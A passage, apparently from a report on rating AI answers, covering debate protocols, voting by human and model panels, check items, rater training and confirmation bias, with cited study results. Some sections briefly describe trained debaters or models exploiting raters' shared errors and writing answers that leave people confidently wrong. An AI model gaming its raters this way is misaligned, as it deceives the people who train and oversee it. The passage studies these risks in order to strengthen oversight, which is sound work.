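For example, five raters judge 100 answers, 20 of which contain a persuasive error. Three raters accept all 20 and judge the other 80 correctly. The other two check more carefully and judge 90% of each kind correctly. On the first pass, the majority verdict always matches the first three raters, so they appear to be right 100% of the time. The careful raters agree with that verdict on 72 of the 80 ordinary answers and 2 of the 20 persuasive ones, so they appear to be right 74% of the time. In fact, the careful raters are right 90% of the time and the other three 80%. The method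 then gives the careful raters less weight, and repeating the steps does not correct the mistake.

### Panels of people judging debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested several ways of combining human verdicts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), the debate study mentioned earlier. Their 507 participants judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing. Participants chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant over three rounds, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that no supersonic aircraft exists.

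| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

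Only debate improved single judges' accuracy. After a debate, 21% of judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After a consultancy, 20% switched to the right statement and 22.5% to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

Debate's 16-point gain is more impressive than its final accuracy. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and it finished at 57.6%, which isn't clearly better than chance in a group of 92 people. Participants who began with a mistaken general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, which is a large gain, but most of them were still wrong.

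Both kinds of voting gave significant gains (p = 0.028). Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had judged debates individually and sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then calculated how each group would have voted. This guarantees that voters didn't influence each other, but a different sorting could have given somewhat different results.

Most of the 19-point gain in the voting rows came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. Three independent voters who are each right 59% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. So voting itself added about 4 points. Before the debate, the groups did worse than individuals, as the jury theorem predicts when individuals are right less than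 half the time.

The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is even smaller. The final difference between 62.5% and 65.3% is two groups out of 72, and the weighted vote was already two groups ahead before the debate.

Voting also did little for groups in which most members began with the wrong general belief. Their majority verdicts improved from 19% to 42% correct, so most were still wrong. In groups where most members began with the right belief, majority verdicts improved from 67% to 83% correct.

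### When raters talk to each other

In another experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes before giving a final verdict. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy barely changed during the discussion, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a hybrid version, each person instead discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose by 5.

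Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Some people saw the others' estimates or the average, and others saw neither. Seeing this information made the group's answers more alike without making the group more accurate, and people became more confident as they converged. Agreement reached this way misleads a developer because it looks like independent confirmation.

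But discussion can help. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) in which one minute of discussion in small groups made the combined answers better than those of people working alone. They also cite Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), who found that social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation among political partisans. In a discussion, unlike in a vote, one person can point out an error the others missed. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, group members had all read the same debate and weren't allowed to look anything up, so they may have had little new information to share.

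A developer can get some of both benefits from a commit-first design, in which each rater records a verdict before the discussion begins, when the other raters can't yet influence it.

### Panels of model judges

Language models are cheap enough to use in large panels, but their errors tend to be much more alike than people's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries that used the same model repeatedly. On the LLMBar benchmark, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. Five judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.3 at 0.68.

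Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 to 9 points. Letting the chance of a correct verdict vary from item to item, much as in the example with persuasive errors, brought the predictions within a point in most cases. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which a cheaper, specialised judge called Jev was confidently wrong according to the reference labels. When three stronger language models judged 83 of these cases, their median verdict matched Jev's wrong answer in 82. A few of the labels may be wrong, which would overstate how often the models shared Jev's errors. None of the juries in the study clearly beat its best single member.

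Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with model judges. The models already knew most of the answers, so in some tests the researchers gave half the judges a false general belief in their instructions and the other half a true one. The table shows the results for single judges.

| Model judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned beliefs, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
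| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant, those for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. These small models also favoured whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

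With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate didn't beat consultancy. Panels of this model only, with assigned beliefs, also gained little from voting. The accuracy of three-judge panels rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and from 52.5% to 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Neither gain was significant. Requiring the judges to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. Much of the loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief.

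Increasing panels from three to seven judges didn't significantly change final accuracy under any rule tested. The mix of models mattered more when judges discussed the debate without having to agree:

| Panel | Judges correct after debate | Judges correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, one model | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 judges, one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 59.5% | 63.1% |
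| 7 judges, mixed models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The improvement in the seven-judge mixed panels was significant (p = 0.006). In single-model panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their view more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs (26% versus 18% with three judges). Mixed panels reversed this pattern (19% versus 26%), although the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges.

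This is evidence that composition matters more than size, but it doesn't show which kind of diversity helped. The judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and demographic persona. Mixed panels were also more accurate before reading the debate, partly because their members were less likely to adopt the false beliefs they were given. Discussion may have helped because these panels contained judges who knew the answer, rather than because their views were diverse. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with mixed panels.

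### Shared errors and diverse raters

Training rewards a model or debater for exploiting errors that judges share. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), systematic errors by judges could allow a dishonest debater to win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. A larger jury doesn't help if its members share the same bias, because the majority verdict will still reflect it.

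Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury has to withstand the most misleading claims a debater could find. The experiments by Carro and colleagues can't test this because the debaters had to defend statements chosen in advance. A jury could judge those statements well and still have a shared weakness that a debater would find if it could choose its own claims.

A post on debate by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly distinguishes random from systematic human error. Asking enough people averages out random errors, but a protocol can avoid a systematic error only by relying on different questions. The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small, fixed share of human judgments. The debater defending the claim can then win only if its argument holds up even when that share is wrong.

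The proposal assumes that people make few errors on the questions they receive. As the post points out, trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions that people often get wrong, even if people rarely make mistakes on ordinary ones. The error rate is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the correct answers to many of the relevant questions.

Diverse backgrounds help a human panel only if they change which answers mislead the raters. Raters from five countries who all judge a medical answer by its tone will make the same mistake. A panel of two general readers and a pharmacist may avoid it, even if all three come from the same town, because the pharmacist can check the content.

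Suppose two specialists replace two of the five raters in the earlier example. On the persuasive items, each specialist is right 80% of the time, and each of the other three raters is still right 20% of the time. The majority now accepts 65% of the persuasive errors, down from 94%. The rate is still high because the other three raters can outvote the specialists. With three specialists and two other raters, it falls to 35%.

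Demographic diversity may be more useful where groups start with different beliefs. In the debate study by Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 responded differently to the same protocol. But adding people with mistaken beliefs to balance a panel can lower its accuracy, as the results for panels with a mistaken majority show. A developer should therefore choose raters by the errors they make, as far as it can measure those errors.

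### Disagreement as a trigger for review

Even an outvoted specialist can be useful if the developer sends disputed answers to someone with more time or knowledge. A single dissenting vote may be the only sign that an answer contains a persuasive error.

Reviewing disagreements catches more persuasive errors when the panel includes specialists. In the original example, all five raters have the same weaknesses. They disagree on 67% of the persuasive items and 62% of the ordinary ones. Reviewing every disagreement would cover 63% of all items, but a third of the persuasive errors would still pass unanimously. With two specialists on the panel, raters disagree on 97% of the persuasive items, and only 2% of the persuasive errors pass unanimously. The specialists therefore help much more by triggering a review than by voting.

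Low stated confidence is another possible trigger for review. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left 28% of the verdicts, so a reviewer would have to judge the other 72%.

Sending only uncertain verdicts to review doesn't work for model judges that have been given a false belief. In the panels run by Carro and colleagues, these judges were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the review would miss the worst errors. The same could happen with people if a model learns to write answers that make them confidently wrong.

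### More raters or more items

With 5,000 judgments to spend, a developer could have one person judge each of 5,000 answers or five people judge each of 1,000.

For training a reward model, single ratings of many answers are often better than majority verdicts on fewer answers, if rater errors are independent. A reward model learns patterns across many answers, so random mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each rater is right 70% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. For estimating an average pattern, a label that is right with probability *p* is equivalent to about (2*p* − 1)² perfect labels. 5,000 single ratings are then equivalent to 800 perfect labels, while 1,000 majority verdicts from five raters each are equivalent to 454.

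A shared error remains whether the developer trains the reward model on single ratings or on majority verdicts. In the example, a model trained on single ratings learns that people accept the persuasive answers 80% of the time, and one trained on majority verdicts learns that they accept them 94% of the time. A developer who collects several ratings should therefore keep all of them instead of reducing them to one verdict, so that the reward model can at least learn that some people objected.

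Several raters are more useful for test sets, where one wrong label can affect every later comparison, and for answers that could cause serious harm. A developer also needs at least two raters on some items to measure disagreement. A developer can save money by starting with two raters and adding a third only if they disagree. This gives the same verdicts as always using three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If raters are independent and right 70% of the time, this method takes an average of 2.42 ratings per item instead of 3.

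This saving leaves fewer chances to spot a persuasive error. If two raters each fall for such an error 80% of the time, both will accept it 64% of the time, and in those cases the developer would not ask the third.

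## Test items with known answers, and rater training

When every rater on a panel makes the same error, their agreement looks just like agreement on a correct verdict. A developer can tell the two apart only on answers already known to be right or wrong. Check items are rating tasks that use such answers, mixed into a rater's ordinary work. They measure true acceptance (*a*) and false acceptance (*f*) directly and can also help train raters. But the usual check items are easy, so they show whether a rater is paying attention and reveal little about whether a persuasive argument would fool them.

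### Excluding, weighting and teaching

Most developers who use check items want to exclude inattentive raters, so they drop anyone who scores below a pass mark. Easy items work best because careful raters almost never fail them, while raters who click at random often do.

Check items can also determine how much weight each rater's vote gets. In the earlier example of weighted voting, three raters who fell for every persuasive error seemed more accurate than two careful colleagues because the majority verdict was the standard. Scoring raters against known answers corrects this only if the check items include persuasive errors. The three raters score 100% on ordinary items alone but 80% on a set with the same mix as the real work, while the careful pair score 90% on both.

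In training, the rater gives a verdict on an item and then sees the correct verdict and the reason for it. Practice alone seems to have helped the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues, and feedback can also show raters which of their habits lead to mistakes. An item can't fairly test a rater who has already seen its answer, so the developer needs separate items for training and testing.

### An item that catches persuadability

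Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who pays attention with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If attentive raters judge an item correctly with probability *p*, this rater's expected score is

θ*p* + (1 − θ)/2.

On an easy item that a fully attentive rater gets right 95% of the time, a rater who pays attention half the time scores 72.5%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend check items with clear-cut answers, in the same format as ordinary items. In their experiments, such items revealed raters' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey questions that tell people to give a particular response to prove they are reading.

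Suppose a test item is a wrong answer with a justification that convinces 80% of attentive raters. On such items, a fully attentive rater scores 20% and one who guesses at random scores 50%. A developer who used these items to exclude careless raters would exclude the attentive ones instead. Raters therefore need separate scores for easy items and persuasive items.

Wen and colleagues did screen out careless raters, but the rest still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers in question answering.

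A developer can test for persuadability by writing matched items and giving each version to different raters. The two numbers in this example come from the opening section, and the explanation is the false but competent-sounding claim that no prime up to the square root divides the number.

| Item | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "3,127 is prime", no explanation | Reject | The rater guessed or made a mistake |
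| "3,127 is prime", with the explanation | Reject | The explanation may have swayed the rater |
| "3,121 is prime", no explanation | Accept | The rater guessed or made a mistake |
| "3,121 is prime", with the explanation | Accept | The rater may distrust explanations |

The same explanation is true for 3,121. If raters accept the wrong answer 40% of the time without the explanation and 65% with it, the explanation has added 25 points to *f*. The matching items for 3,121 show whether it added as much to *a*. Raters need enough time to test the sixteen possible divisors, because otherwise the item measures how fast they can divide.

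A developer can produce more of these items by having a model argue for answers known to be wrong, as Palod and colleagues did, and keeping the arguments that mislead attentive people in a pilot. This selection makes *f* higher on these items than in ordinary work, so they are better for comparing raters or protocols than for estimating how many wrong answers raters usually accept.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

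Raters who have just met several persuasive errors may start rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make uncertain yes-or-no judgments, separates this from better judgment. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of correctness, and that the rater accepts the answer if this impression is stronger than a cutoff. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

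*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*f*).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. A more suspicious rater has a higher cutoff but the same *d*′. The first row below uses the acceptance rates from Protocol A in the opening section.

| Rater | *a* | *f* | *a* − *f* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.03 |
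| More suspicious | 69% | 30% | 0.39 | 1.03 |
| Much more suspicious | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Better at telling answers apart | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.81 |

*f* falls from 60% to 30% in both the second and last rows. In the second row, raters also reject 21 more of every 100 correct answers, which a developer who tested them only on wrong answers would miss. Check items therefore have to include correct answers with convincing justifications.

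Some suspicion can still be useful. Discrimination, *a* − *f*, rises from 0.30 to 0.39 in the second row because the original cutoff was too lenient, but the extra suspicion in the third row cancels the gain. Protocol B, with acceptance rates of 75% and 25%, has a *d*′ of 1.35. In this model, telling Protocol A's raters to be stricter could not alone produce that result.

### Calibration

If raters also say how likely each answer is to be correct, check items can show whether their confidence is justified. A rater is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers they give a 70% chance turn out to be correct. A reliability table makes the comparison. This one covers an imaginary rater's forecasts for 20 check items:

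| Stated chance that the answer is correct | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The rater is well calibrated except when very confident. The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used for debate judges, averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. When the rater is 90% sure, a correct answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total over all 20 answers is 4.50, so the Brier score is 0.225. More than half of the total (2.43) comes from the three wrong answers that the rater was 90% sure about, which makes them a good place for a developer to start looking for persuasive errors.

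If the rater had said 70% instead of 90%, the score would have improved to 0.205. But calibration alone isn't enough. Eleven of the 20 answers are correct, so a rater who said 55% every time would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.248, but wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Calibration also depends on the mix of items. If the developer adds more items with persuasive errors, the share of correct answers in the top row falls even though the rater hasn't changed. Good calibration on easy check items therefore gives little reason to trust a rater's confidence in a well-argued answer.

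### How many items it takes

Suppose a rater accepts 8 of 20 wrong answers, a measured false acceptance rate of 40%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in this estimate, is

√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*) = √(0.4 × 0.6/20) = 0.11,

or about 11 points. The rater's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 61%. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 267 wrong answers.

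A pass mark based on 20 items will therefore misclassify many raters. If the developer drops anyone who accepts more than 10 of the 20, about 13% of raters with a true rate of 40% will fail by chance, and about 24% of raters with a true rate of 60% will pass.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of check items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 400 ratings that means 20 items, and if half of them are correct answers, only ten measure *f*. The standard error is then about 15 percentage points. Ten items may be enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but they are too few to rank attentive raters by how easily they are persuaded.

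When raters' pay depends on check items, adding more items also helps less than a developer might hope. Liu and colleagues analysed a scheme that pays a bonus to raters who score well enough on *n* check items. Raters adjust their effort to the test, and the company's loss from being unable to observe that effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). By that formula, going from 20 items to 80 cuts the loss by somewhat more than half.

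Estimates for a group are much more precise than estimates for one rater. If 50 raters each judge a different set of 20 wrong answers, the standard error of their combined rate is about 1.5 percentage points, not counting differences between raters. If they all judge the same 20, the result still depends heavily on which 20 the developer picked. Check items are therefore better for comparing two protocols than two raters.

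### What workplace appraisal teaches about training

Most research on rater training concerns managers who appraise employees. *Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, compares four kinds of training:

- Rater error training warns people about common errors, such as the halo effect and leniency.
- Performance dimension training familiarises raters with the qualities they will rate.
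- Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard for each quality.
- Behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice and record what people do.

In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence found that raters who were trained to avoid halo and leniency became less accurate. Such raters may simply learn to give lower scores and to vary them more across qualities. For example, an employee who deserves 6 out of 7 for each of punctuality, teamwork and skill might get 5, 6 and 3 from a trained rater. These scores show less sign of halo or leniency, but they are less accurate.

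The evidence that error training does harm is mixed. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* mentions other studies in which it had virtually no effect on accuracy, but these don't support using it either.

According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results. Raters learn what good and poor performance look like on each quality, so that they all apply the same standard. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that this training improves accuracy.

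Borman's differential accuracy and behavioural accuracy seemed to improve most. Differential accuracy is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the expert scores for the same people. Marking everyone down by two points doesn't change that correlation, so the improvement can't come from added severity alone. In the terms used above, it is closer to a rise in *d*′ than to a change of cutoff.

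Practice may account for much of the benefit of rater training. In an experiment with a stricter control group than earlier studies used, repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Lessons about accurate rating increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to judging AI answers. Accuracy in these studies usually means closeness to scores set by experts, so teaching the experts' standard helps almost by definition. Such teaching should also help with qualities such as tone or harmfulness, where raters often disagree about what counts as good. But it doesn't ensure that raters catch factual errors, because two raters can agree that a false claim deserves the lowest score and both fail to notice it. Managers also don't usually rate work that a training process has optimised to win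 their approval.

Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work, even outside the office. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on how well the assessment tools worked. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and surgeons may already share a standard for stitching.

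The research suggests avoiding warnings about confident answers. Such warnings closely resemble error training, and would probably make raters reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Practice on matched items, with feedback that shows which check would have exposed the error, gives raters something specific to do. To find out whether this practice works, a developer would have to compare *a* and *f* on new items before and after the training.

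### How developers screen and train raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (2022), one of its early models trained with RLHF. Its screening test compared how candidates and the researchers flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that annotation still relied on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset that labels harmful behaviour in models' reasoning traces, tested twelve candidate annotators on its labelling scheme. The test focused on labels that are easy to confuse, such as "risk acknowledgment" and "performative safety". Eight candidates scored above 60% and were hired. The annotators and researchers later reviewed their disagreements together and refined the label definitions.

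For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a dataset for classifying unsafe prompts, six university students first labelled the same 30 prompts. This helped them use the harm scale the same way and exposed ambiguous cases. The researchers then finalised the guidelines.

Both projects closely resemble frame-of-reference training and let raters' disagreements shape the standard. They prepare raters to apply categories consistently, but neither tests whether raters can resist a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

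### Agreeing with the item writers

A rater passes a check item by agreeing with whoever wrote its answer key. Suppose a developer uses 20 items with a pass mark of 19, and the key is wrong on two of them because its writers fell for a persuasive error in each. A rater who judges every item correctly scores 18 and fails, while one who makes only the writers' two mistakes scores 20.

Matters of opinion may have no correct answer. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied methods that remove raters with unusual labelling patterns. They used two datasets in which separate quality checks had already identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. One dataset contained safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers, and the other contained a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers.

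The methods for removing spammers often removed honest raters who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while the methods mostly screened for random answers.

These methods compare raters with each other instead of with an answer key. An answer key with a strict pass mark will exclude the same dissenters if the key just records what most people think. A developer can reduce this by limiting check items to questions with a demonstrable answer, and by reading the reasons raters gave for their answers before dropping those who fail.

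### Recognising the items

A check item measures normal behaviour only if the rater doesn't know it is a test. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that when the pool of items is small, items repeat and workers flag them. Raters may also share them with each other, and Liu and colleagues mention collusion as a risk.

Suppose a rater accepts 60% of wrong answers in ordinary work but only 10% of those they recognise as tests. If they recognise half of the check items, their measured false acceptance rate is 35%, and the developer would think the protocol works much better than it does.

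Raters remember persuasive items especially easily because they are unusual. Replacing them also takes a lot of effort, since each one needs a known answer, a convincing false argument and a pilot test. If they make up a large share of the work, raters will learn to expect tricks and become more suspicious of ordinary answers. Keeping persuasive items rare avoids this, but then each rater sees too few of them for a precise measurement.

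### Questions without an answer key

The main limit of check items is that someone must already know the answer. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) notes that check items may not be usable for open-ended tasks such as writing content, which need manual checks afterwards. Human ratings matter most for questions whose answers are hard to check, and check items are scarcest for those questions.

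One way to create test items with known answers is to plant an error in good work, as the studies of model-written critiques did. Another is to pay an expert to spend days on a question that a rater will judge in minutes. Both methods assume that raters who do well on these items will also do well on questions with no known answer. This may be false if planted errors are easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, or if experts can settle only the simpler questions.

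Without an answer key, a developer can still check whether raters are consistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a stable preference. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

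For their main result they used *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of 150 prompts that 100 people had rated for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme and calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency = variance of the scores within the theme / expected variance in random groups of the same rater's scores.

A value near 1 means a rater's scores for prompts on the same theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. On average, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful.

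They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, 17 of 150 labels (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent half voted, and another 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. Together these make 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons.

It is also unclear whether the filter removes the right raters. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful, with many borderline cases. A rater who carefully separates mild from serious prompts about animal cruelty will give varied scores within that theme and may count as inconsistent, while a rater who marks everything about animals as harmful will count as consistent. Because there are no correct labels to compare against, the result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that filtering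 improved the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The study also found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire. Inconsistencies persisted even among raters who passed attention checks, which is further evidence that these checks miss problems other than carelessness.

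A more direct test is to show raters the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeating items requires no answer key and can identify raters whose scores are close to random. It can't identify persuadable raters, because someone who accepts the same convincing error both times is still consistent.

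## Giving raters more time, expertise and tools

Check items can reveal which raters fall for persuasive errors, but they don't help those raters catch errors in ordinary work. A more direct remedy is to give raters what they need to check answers themselves. For example, a rater with time to divide 3,127 by 53 can find that 3,127 isn't prime, instead of judging whether an argument that it is prime sounds right.

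This reasoning assumes that the rater has enough time, knows what to look for, and looks for evidence against the answer as well as for it. Giving raters enough time can be expensive. An AI can produce an analysis within moments, but, as *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out, establishing whether it is reliable may require reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. The other two assumptions can fail however much time the rater has.

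### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested all three premises with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first said how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research. For example, when two Lojban translations differed by one word, the first suggestion was to look up that word.

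The suggestions did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them (p = 0.19). Participants could have reached 75% by adopting GPT-4's answer every time. Research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. It was still of some use, because over the whole procedure participants moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

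These accuracy figures don't show how well people told correct answers from wrong ones. People could reach 74% accuracy by accepting 95% of correct answers and 89% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.06, or by accepting 85% of correct answers and 59% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.26.

### How research confirms a wrong answer

Many participants said they became more confident when their research turned up nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One person, whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

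A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming them can seem to support its conclusion. An answer about evidence law might describe three real exceptions to the hearsay rule, which keeps second-hand statements out of court, and then misapply one of them. A rater who looks up the exceptions will find all three, but they would exist whether or not the conclusion was right.

Finding no contradiction is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose 75% of answers are correct, and a search exposes a share *s* of the wrong ones and never seems to refute a correct one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the answer is correct is

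0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25(1 − *s*)).

If the search exposes 80% of wrong answers, the chance rises from 75% to 94%. If it exposes only 20%, which is more realistic for someone working in an unfamiliar field, the chance rises to just 79%.

Even the weak search should lower average confidence in wrong answers. It leaves the rater 79% confident in four out of five wrong answers and certain that the fifth is wrong, for an average of 63%. In the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose, which makes the result look like bias and not just bad luck with the search. But GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and for some of these the easiest pages to find online may support the wrong answer.

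Participants often didn't know what to look for either. Experts judged that, on average, only 39% of the suggestions for those 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The model that made the mistake also wrote the suggestions, so they may have steered people away from the part it got wrong.

Offering raters more time and money didn't solve the problem. In the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 39 of the participants could research for longer than 20 minutes and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Few of them took the extra time, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

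Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, and two scored 50% and 58%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result gives some support to the stricter commit-first protocol.

### Questioning the model

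Before the main study, the same researchers ran an experiment in which 192 people could question GPT-3.5 but not search the web. Each person answered four questions from the same fields and spent about seven minutes on each. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on three of the four.

People who only questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). People who first read the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, but an exploratory analysis found that the opposing arguments helped when the model's initial answer was wrong.

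The published figures also give a rough estimate of how often people accepted the model's right and wrong answers. Across the two groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong, so they accepted at most 62.5% of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% then implies that they accepted about 82% of its correct ones. Discrimination, the difference between these rates, was therefore about 0.20, compared with zero for someone who adopts every answer. For training a model, these people would have been better raters than their accuracy suggests. But in 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation, so people didn't have to catch the error.

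An earlier experiment of this kind had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people two sets of four-option questions and let them consult a chatbot on both. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other came from QuALITY and was about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

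| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
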